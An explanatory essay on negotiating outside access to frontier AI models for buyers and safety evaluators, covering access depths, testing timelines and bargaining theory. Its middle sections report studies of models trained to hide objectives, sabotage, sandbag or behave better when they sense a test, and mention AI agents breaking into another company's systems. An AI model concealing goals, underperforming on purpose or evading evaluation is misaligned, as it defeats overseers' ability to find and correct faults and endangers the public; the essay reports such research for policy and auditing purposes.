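# Bargaining over access to frontier AI models: licences, audit rights and private valuations

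## Who bargains over access, and over what

Access to a frontier AI model is permission to use it, test it or look inside it. A frontier model is a general-purpose system at the edge of what current AI can do. The best-known companies that train such models mostly keep them closed, meaning that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay on servers the company controls. Outsiders reach the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Anyone who wants more access than an ordinary customer gets has to ask the company, and the two sides then negotiate what the outsider may do with the model, for how long, at what price, and what it may disclose afterwards. Legal duties now back some of these agreements, but much is still negotiable.

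### The parties

The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the model and controls access to it. It asks buyers to pay and to keep to permitted uses, and it asks inspectors to protect its trade secrets and not to delay a release. It also usually chooses which buyers and inspectors it deals with. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and described them as gatekeepers that can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Two years later, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that experts were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

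A buyer is a firm or public body that wants to use the model, such as a bank that builds it into customer service. It wants a capable model at a predictable price, some assurance that the version it has built on will stay available, and freedom to use the model for its own purposes.

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model, or a developer's safety practices, and reports on them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists several. METR measures how well AI systems can do substantial general tasks, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend), and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Evaluators ask for background information, time, the right to publish, and deeper access than customers have.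 In October 2026, according to Reuters, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and openness about redactions, the passages a developer has removed from an evaluator's report.

Governments take part in several capacities. A ministry may be a buyer, and its purposes can include military ones that a developer does not want to serve. A government institute may do much the same work as an evaluator. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. A government can also use regulation to demand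 what others have to request. The same state may do all of this at once, so a developer that rejects a ministry's terms as a customer may have to consider what other parts of that state could do.

### The terms

Nine terms recur in these negotiations: depth of model access, information, time before release, permitted uses, price, exclusivity, confidentiality, publication and termination. Buyers care most about permitted uses, price and termination, while evaluators care most about depth of access, information, time before release and publication.

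Depth determines which operations an outsider may perform on the model. Information is what the developer tells the outsider about the model: its training data, the tools and settings it runs with, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats depth and information separately. The distinction matters because a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction in its system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. An evaluator who has seen the system prompt can much more easily tell which explanation is correct.

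Time before release is often the scarcest item. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is tied to the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough to run existing benchmarks and make basic attempts to get round the safeguards, but rarely enough to design a new test or to repair and rerun one that failed.

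Permitted-use terms set what a buyer may build and for whom, and can determine whether a researcher may test the model at all. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, which can look just like abuse to the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers enforcing their terms of service could suspend or end the accounts of people doing this work, and that few developers had adequate appeals. Termination clauses therefore matter to both buyers and researchers. A buyer may lose a product that depends on the model, and a researcher who loses access to a particular version can no longer replicate their own results.

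The price of a commercial licence usually depends on the amount of text processed. A buyer might also want exclusivity, a promise to withhold the same access from others, to get a head start on its rivals. The nearest equivalent in evaluation is the concern that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

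Confidentiality terms can prevent an outside assessor from releasing its findings after it has completed its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Under these contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The assessor may use its work for research and academic publication only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

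### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its internal calculations, called activations, produce a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The model turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token. The three depths of access differ in how much of this process an outsider can see or change.

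Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts to a model and see only its outputs. Such access can still be extensive. Charnock and colleagues include snapshots of the model from different points in training, "helpful-only" versions that the developer has not trained to refuse, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and the option of switching off the classifiers that block dangerous prompts and replies. However, evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears.

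Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the output probabilities. Suppose a model gives a certain one-token answer once in ten thousand tries. An evaluator who can only sample needs tens of thousands of queries to measure that rate reliably, while one who can read the probabilities sees it immediately. This access creates a new risk for the developer, because a skilled analyst can use the probabilities to infer details of the model's size and architecture.

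White-box access covers a model's weights and activations and includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Evaluators can then look for internal signs of deception, or alter the model's internal states to bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal. This access also gives outsiders their best chance of reconstructing parts of the model. A developer can still keep the weights on its premises by running the evaluator's operations on its own servers and returning the results, or by having the evaluator work on site.

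Papers draw these boundaries in different places. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, where the evaluator also chooses the formula that training minimises. Hurel and colleagues put training data and development documents under white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat these as information. Two parties could sign a contract for "grey-box access" and later disagree about what it covers, so it is safer to list the permitted operations.

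Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels to make requests easier to state. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with training snapshots, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and classifiers that can be switched off | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training, statements about internal tests, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models that pose low systemic risk |
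| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, control of sampling, output probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Adds breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability; cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result |

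The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and the paper matches its levels to those phrases in that order. This is the authors' own reading of a loosely worded code, based on what developers had made public by January 2026, but it is still a useful measure. AL1 is supposed to be the minimum under the code, and the one-week windows for the two Claude models fell well short of it. At the other end, the authors knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, as the commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire, an interpretability company, is to analyse model internals at OpenAI under an agreement of November 2026.

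The parties can trade one dimension of access against another. A developer that cannot spare four weeks might offer output probabilities, so that the evaluator needs fewer samples to reach a firm result. But more of one dimension does not always make up for less of another. A backdoor remains very hard to find from outputs alone, even if the evaluator has the whole training set, and an evaluator with five days can make little use of a large set of documents.

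### Reservation value, fallback and surplus

In bargaining theory, a party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. For example, a buyer can turn to a rival's model, an evaluator can test the public version after release, and a developer can release on the strength of its own tests. The fallback determines the party's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept. A deal creates a surplus for the buyer and seller to divide, equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost.

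For example, a public agency might want an unreleased model evaluated. The evaluation is worth 10 to the agency and costs the developer 6 in staff time, security work and delay. The agency would pay at most 10 and the developer would accept no less than 6, so any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The total surplus is 4 whatever the price, but the price determines how the two sides split it. At a price of 8, each side gains 2; at 9, the developer gains 3 and the agency 1.

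Now let only the developer know that its cost is 6. This makes its reservation value a private valuation, one that the other side can merely estimate. Suppose the agency thinks that any cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, and that it can make one final offer, *p*. The developer accepts if its cost is below *p*, which from the agency's point of view has a probability of *p*/10, and the agency then gains 10 − *p*. Its expected gain is

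*p*(10 − *p*)/10,

which is highest at *p* = 5, where it equals 2.5. An offer of 6 would bring 2.4. So the agency offers 5, the developer refuses because 5 does not cover its cost, and a surplus of 4 goes to waste. Neither side has made a mistake.

The agency can't rely on a developer's claim that its cost is 6, because a developer with a cost of 2 would say the same if that raised the offer from 5 to 6. The agency could guarantee a deal by offering 10, but it would then gain nothing. In this example, letting the developer name the price would help. If the developer knows that the evaluation is worth 10 to the agency, it will ask for slightly less than 10, and the agency will agree. That solution fails once the agency's valuation is also private. An impossibility theorem from 1983 shows that, in general, no voluntary procedure can then secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

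### Where safety access departs from an ordinary sale

Unlike the agency in the example, evaluators rarely pay for safety-relevant access, which a developer grants so that others can assess a model's risks. Harrington and Vermeulen found that even ordinary API charges can be a barrier for independent researchers. More often, the developer pays the evaluator. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or credits for using its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Larger payments would give readers reason to doubt an assessor's verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence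 among the things an evaluator needs, and rules out equity in the company under evaluation.

Without a payment to cover its cost of 6, a developer will agree to an evaluation only if it gains at least that much in another form, such as the trust of customers or regulators. Because the two sides mostly don't bargain over price, they make concessions on scope and publication rights. Transluce, for example, will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about it. Anthropic is developing a tiered scheme. According to Reuters, evaluators on the lowest tier would carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those on higher tiers would have more access and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could challenge in public. Evaluators on the lowest tier would therefore not gain more freedom to publish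 by accepting narrower access.

Unlike a payment, a concession of this kind changes the size of the surplus as well as its division. Suppose the evaluator in the example gives up fine-tuning, which halves the developer's cost to 3 but also halves the value of the evaluation to 5. The surplus drops from 4 to 2. If the evaluator instead agrees to leave out an architectural detail that doesn't affect its conclusions, the cost might fall to 4 and the value only to 9, which raises the surplus to 5. Good negotiators look for concessions of the second sort, which are hard to find when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap is a key sticking point.

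## What each side gains and loses from safety access

A developer that grants unpaid access can predict some expenses, such as staff time, but has to guess how likely a leak is and how much a better reputation is worth. Evaluators and governments make similar guesses about what they stand to gain and lose. None of the parties has to consider how much a test is worth to people outside the negotiation.

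### What the developer risks

Deeper access could let an outsider reconstruct more of a model's design, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might expose its weights. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety classifiers also learns which tricks defeat the model's safeguards, and those findings would help attackers if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse the model directly, for instance by using a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack.

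When evaluators work remotely, thieves can also attack through the evaluators' computers and networks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list model theft, manipulation and the removal of data among the threats, and include states among the possible attackers. They would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible for now. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, think evaluators are unlikely to leak secrets, and that secure access technology and safeguards from other industries could contain most of the risk.

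Those safeguards take up staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work for as long as it lasts. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have few employees who know how to do this, and that they may be busy.

An evaluation that reports alarming behaviour may also put off the developer's customers, and a warning that the developer received before release could presumably help a claimant in court if the harm later occurred. Deeper access makes such findings more likely, but evaluators with more time and context also raise fewer false alarms.

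All these burdens matter more to a developer when its rivals avoid them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for routine outside audits of frontier developers, but concede that responsible companies could be at a disadvantage if only some companies take part.

### The price of a week's delay

Delay is the easiest cost to express in money. Suppose a developer's revenue is 65 billion dollars a year and a new model will add 5%, or 3.25 billion dollars a year. Each week of delay then costs about 62 million dollars, and holding back the release for the EU code's 20 business days would cost about 250 million.

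The answer depends heavily on the assumed 5%. At 1%, a week costs 12.5 million, and at 20% it costs 250 million. The calculation also counts revenue rather than profit, and it treats every sale missed that week as permanently lost, although some customers would buy later. But a customer who switches to a rival that week may stay there for years.

Testing does not delay a release if the developer would not have been ready anyway. An evaluator can start on an early version while the developer finishes its own preparations. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly over 20 business days, so the evaluator may report on a version rather different from the one the public receives.

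### What the developer gains

Outside testers sometimes find faults early, when they are easier to fix. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in pre-release tests, and that the developers dealt with them before launch. A developer's own staff may miss such problems because they share the same assumptions or are under pressure to approve a release on time.

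The second gain is customers' trust. A bank or hospital that wants to use a frontier model can't easily check the developer's safety claims, and an independent audit would save each buyer from having to try. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to do better in procurement, especially with governments and regulated industries. They also expect audits to give insurers, some of whom now exclude AI-related harms, the data they need to cover them. If something went wrong, an audit could help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care. These predictions are plausible, but the people making them are not neutral, since several of the paper's many co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

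A developer may also hope that voluntary access will reduce the pressure for regulation, but so far it has not removed that pressure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes growing momentum towards compulsory audits, with recent laws in New York City, California and the EU, and US proposals for frontier developers in particular. Calls for independent oversight grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Voluntary access can also weaken a developer's case against regulation. Brundage and colleagues note that early norms influence what later rules can realistically demand, so a developer that grants deep access now will find it harder to argue later that such access is impractical.

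### What evaluators and governments gain and lose

An evaluator with pre-release access can warn of a danger before it reaches the public. Without that access, it can still test the commercial version after release, but this is a poor substitute. According to Charnock and colleagues, the safeguards on a released product can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically sound result.

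Evaluators also have to commit scarce experts at short notice and risk their reputation on results they may have had little time to check. If an evaluator misses a serious fault after a few days of shallow testing, the developer can still tell customers that outsiders examined the model. Evaluators may still accept tight limits when the alternative is no outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

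Governments learn early what new models can do, which helps them prepare for emerging risks and decide which models to buy for sensitive work. But they have to hire scarce specialists and protect the secrets they receive, and they may share the blame if a model they tested later causes harm. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility.

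### Why the public's benefit gets left out

Most of the people whom a faulty model might harm take no part in the negotiation, so a developer may refuse testing even when its total expected benefit exceeds its cost. In the earlier example, a week costs the developer 62 million dollars. Suppose that testing during that week has a 2% chance of preventing an incident that would cost the developer 1 billion dollars and everyone else 4 billion. The developer's expected gain is 2% of 1 billion, or 20 million, so it refuses. The expected gain to the developer and everyone else combined is 2% of 5 billion, or 100 million, which exceeds the 62 million cost.

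The evaluator can't close this gap because, although it may care a great deal about the public, it can't collect 42 million dollars from the people it would protect. Legal liability would help if it made the developer pay for more of the harm. A government comes closer to representing the victims, but many of them may live in other countries.

Knowledge gained from an evaluation also spreads to other developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several developers can spot common problems and pass on good safety practices. This benefits the public, but it also gives competitors free lessons from an evaluation that another developer paid for.

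### What deeper access finds

The size of these benefits depends on whether deeper access reveals more. The best-known experiment on this is the 2025 auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One group of researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective using tests of the model's behaviour, tools for interpreting its internals, and analysis of its training data.

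Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in the game succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, emphasises that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the losing team lacked. Because that team also lacked access to the model's internals, the game can't show how much each kind of access contributed. It also involved only one model and one losing team, which might have been less skilled or less lucky.

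AI agents can replay such a game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with access to internals and training data solved the game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

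AuditBench is less favourable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful additional tool was a black-box one, which raised the success rate to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

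White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, apparently because the investigator often misread noisy results or followed false leads. AuditBench did not test searching the training data, which was the winning teams' main advantage in 2025. Its best tool also needed more control over the model's input than a chat product offers, so even an evaluator who wants only black-box access may have reason to negotiate for that control.

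Whether a model hides its behaviour seems to matter a great deal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which other staff had trained to sabotage the company openly. He correctly identified which were saboteurs within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts generated by an automated tester. The tester had flagged only one of the three saboteurs, and he caught the other two by reading individual transcripts. *Pando* (2026) found that questioning a model worked at least as well as white-box methods when the model explained itself truthfully, but some white-box methods had an advantage when its explanations were missing or false.

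Deliberate concealment can defeat white-box tools as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could spot models that deliberately underperformed. Black-box methods were unreliable. Tools that read the models' activations were more promising, but quirks in honest models could make their results misleading. Further training on correct examples brought out hidden abilities most consistently, but it also improved some honest models, and the investigators still could not reliably tell honest models from underperforming ones.

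How useful a tool is also depends on which fault auditors are looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box methods all helped auditors find planted racial biases, but one of them made planted age biases harder to find. Researchers planted the behaviour in all these experiments, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

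### How far one kind of access can replace another

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and larger detection models, and found that it depends on the task. Extra queries and computing power mattered most for checking whether a classifier treated two groups differently, and access to internals added little. An auditor trying to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another did no better than chance with yes-or-no outputs alone.

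Researchers tested lie detectors on four open-weight language models. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the internal layer closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they averaged 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer might therefore be able to offer a single layer and keep the rest private. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, averaging 0.67 even with full access, so neither side should treat the trade-off between transcripts and layers as fixed.

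### When models recognise tests

Black-box testing is also less reliable if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is evaluating it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies, presents this "evaluation awareness" as the main reason to give outsiders deeper access. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this, but it cites experiments to support its argument.

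One study, a joint project with OpenAI, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with standard black-box access can't make these edits. An evaluator who only reads the reasoning can also miss test awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tools that read internal activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model expressed awareness at a rate of 0.8%.

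Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, they should get every kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary.

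The experiments are good evidence that these methods reveal things that prompts miss. They are weaker evidence that outsiders would find problems the developer had missed, because Anthropic's own staff made the Mythos finding. The sandbagging game also gives reason to doubt that activation readings are always trustworthy. Still, equal access should cost less than creating new tools for an evaluator, because the developer can share the ones it has already built.

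### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model produced part of the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list omits the many evaluations whose length nobody published. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
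|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
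| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues describe the time for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as one week and as less than a week. The British institute received the model on 22 September 2025, seven days before its release, which left at most five full working days for testing. METR had more time with GPT-5. It received a first version four weeks before the release and worked on it for three weeks.

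The two 2026 entries show no move towards 20 business days. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the last days of January, less than two weeks before the release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), declined to give a formal assessment. According to the GPT-5.5 card, SecureBio tested two early versions from 2 to 9 April for biological risks.

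### What anyone knows about these valuations

Outsiders can observe some of the terms that the parties accept, and experiments show how often particular tools find planted faults, but outsiders can rarely observe a party's valuation directly. Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to revealing one, because it shows that the time available was less than the minimum Apollo would accept for a formal verdict.

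Other valuations have to be inferred from conduct. Charnock and colleagues reason that developers may gain more than they lose from outside assessments, since they often agree to them when no law requires it. That inference applies only to the kind of access developers have agreed to, which has mostly been brief and black-box, so it is little evidence of whether they would gain from four weeks of white-box testing. The short testing windows suggest that developers highly value releasing quickly, but a shortage of staff to supervise evaluators could also explain them.

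Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often evaluators leak secrets, how much profit developers lose when testing delays a release, how much business an audit attracts, or how far voluntary access reduces the pressure for regulation. The benefit to third parties is just as uncertain. A developer knows its own revenue and release schedule much better than an evaluator does, but it too may be guessing about leaks and customers' trust.

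## Why worthwhile deals fail when valuations are private

When both sides' valuations are private, each has a reason to seem reluctant, the buyer to get a lower price and the seller to get a higher one. If both exaggerate their reluctance, the buyer may offer less than the seller demands, even though the most the buyer would pay is more than the least the seller would accept.

To see how much surplus is lost when valuations are private, suppose a developer could give a buyer access to a model for one project, which is worth *v* to the buyer and would cost the developer *c*. Each party knows its own figure, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (say, in millions of dollars). The deal is worthwhile if *v* exceeds *c*, which happens half the time. When it does, the gap averages 1/3, so if every worthwhile deal went through, the average surplus per negotiation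 would be 1/6.

Suppose the parties agree to state their figures honestly and trade at the midpoint. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who expects the developer to be honest gains 0.16 on average by bidding 0.8, which secures every worthwhile deal. It gains 0.21 on average by bidding 0.53, because the lower price on the remaining deals more than makes up for the deals it loses. The developer has a matching reason to overstate its cost, so the agreement to be honest does not hold.

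### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules can reduce the waste but can't remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) for one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible good. They assumed that each party knows only its own valuation, which gives no clue to the other's. The buyer's possible values and the seller's possible costs overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, and any figure within each range could be the true one. Both parties value each extra dollar equally, so they are indifferent to risk.

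The theorem shows that no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal and avoid every wasteful one while meeting three requirements. First, participation is voluntary, meaning that each party, knowing its own valuation but not the other's, expects to do at least as well as it would under its fallback. Second, the budget balances, meaning that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Third, the procedure is incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting its true valuation if it expects the other to be honest.

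Requiring incentive compatibility makes sense even though real negotiators don't report their valuations to anyone. Suppose a mediator asks each side for its valuation in confidence, then plays the strategy that a side with that valuation would have used in the real negotiation. Lying to the mediator would be no better than choosing the wrong strategy for oneself, so both sides tell the truth and the result is the same as before. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that anything impossible with honest reports is also impossible with haggling, sealed bids or any other set of rules.

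The proof works by comparing the gains that honesty requires with the surplus that trade creates. In the example, an efficient procedure would let a developer with cost *c* sell with probability 1 − *c*, the chance that the buyer's value is higher. A developer with a cost of 0.40 could claim 0.41. It would then sell with probability 0.59, on the same terms as a developer whose cost really is 0.41, but each sale would cost it 0.01 less. To remain honest, it must therefore expect to gain at least 0.0059 more than the developer with the higher cost. Adding up such steps from *c* to 1 gives a minimum expected gain of

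(1 − *c*)²/2,

which is 0.18 for a cost of 0.40 and averages 1/6 over all possible costs. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6. Honesty therefore requires gains of 1/3 in total, while trade creates only 1/6. The missing 1/6 would have to come from outside.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest sufficient subsidy as

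∫ *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is the probability that the cost is below *t*, *G*(*t*) is the probability that the value is below *t*, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost. In the example this is the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, which is again 1/6.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) uses a procedure in its proof that shows where the subsidy would go. Whenever *v* exceeds *c*, the buyer pays *c* and the developer receives *v*. Neither can influence its own price, so neither has any reason to lie. But each gains the full surplus, *v* − *c*, and somebody has to cover the difference between the two payments, which is the same amount. In the example, an outside funder would have to spend as much as the surplus the deals create, which would make sense only if the deals also benefited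 people outside the negotiation.

### What different bargaining rules achieve

Without a subsidy, no rules can do better in the example than to complete the deals in which *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game that achieves this. The buyer and developer each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the developer's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade. In one equilibrium, the developer asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and neither can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps to its own.

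If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer offers 0.62, the developer asks for 0.52, and they trade at 0.57. But if *v* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.55, the developer asks for 0.58, and they don't trade, losing a surplus of 0.2. Overall, trade happens with probability 9/32, and the average surplus is 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. Under these rules, 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but only 16% of the surplus is lost, because the deals that fail are the ones that would have created the least surplus.

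In many real negotiations, one side instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer names a final price *p*, it gains *p* − *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so its best price is *p* = (1 + *c*)/2. A developer with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.7 and loses every buyer whose value is between 0.4 and 0.7. Across all costs and values, trade happens a quarter of the time, and the average combined gain per negotiation is 1/8. If the buyer makes the final offer, it names *v*/2, and the probability of trade and the average combined gain are the same.

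The developer may still prefer to make a final offer. With a final offer, it keeps two thirds of the surplus, or 0.083 on average, compared with 0.070 under the sealed-offer rules, which divide a larger surplus equally. A party that can impose a final offer can therefore gain by doing so, even though the total surplus is smaller.

| Rules | When trade happens | Probability of trade | Average surplus | Share of maximum |
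|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | *v* exceeds *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed offers | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Developer's final offer | *v* is at least (1 + *c*)/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* above it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

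The last row covers the case where the two sides can trade only through a broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker would restrict trade to keep a profitable margin between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. An intermediary therefore helps only if it is guided by something other than its own profit.

The 84% depends on both parties committing to walk away for good if their first offers fail, which people may find hard to do. In the failed deal above, the buyer can work out from the request for 0.58 that the developer's cost is 0.5, and the developer can work out from the buyer's offer that the buyer's value is 0.7. Both then know that they are giving up a joint gain of 0.2. According to Ausubel and colleagues, parties walk away from a known gain like this with probability 7/32. If they expect to reopen talks in such cases, they will make different first offers,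 and the calculation no longer holds.

People seem able to learn the strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which people bargained under these rules for 50 rounds each, and their offers agreed well with the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson had calculated. Most licence negotiators never get that much practice with the same rules.

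### Delay as a way to show a strong position

A buyer can't lower the price merely by claiming that access is worth little to it, but it may be able to lower the price by waiting. Suppose the developer asks for 0.6 today and would accept 0.5 after a delay that destroys 30% of the deal's value. A buyer that values access at 0.9 gains 0.3 by agreeing now and only 0.28 by waiting. A buyer that values it at 0.7 gains 0.1 now and 0.14 by waiting. Waiting is therefore credible evidence of a low valuation, because a buyer with a high valuation would gain more by agreeing now.

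Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, models a full negotiation of this kind. At first both sides stay silent. As time passes, each becomes more pessimistic about the possible gains, since a keener partner would already have made an offer. Eventually the party who expects to gain more makes the first offer, and the timing of that offer reveals the party's valuation. The other side either accepts at once or waits again before making a counter-offer, which the first side accepts. Every worthwhile deal goes through after some delay and at most two offers.

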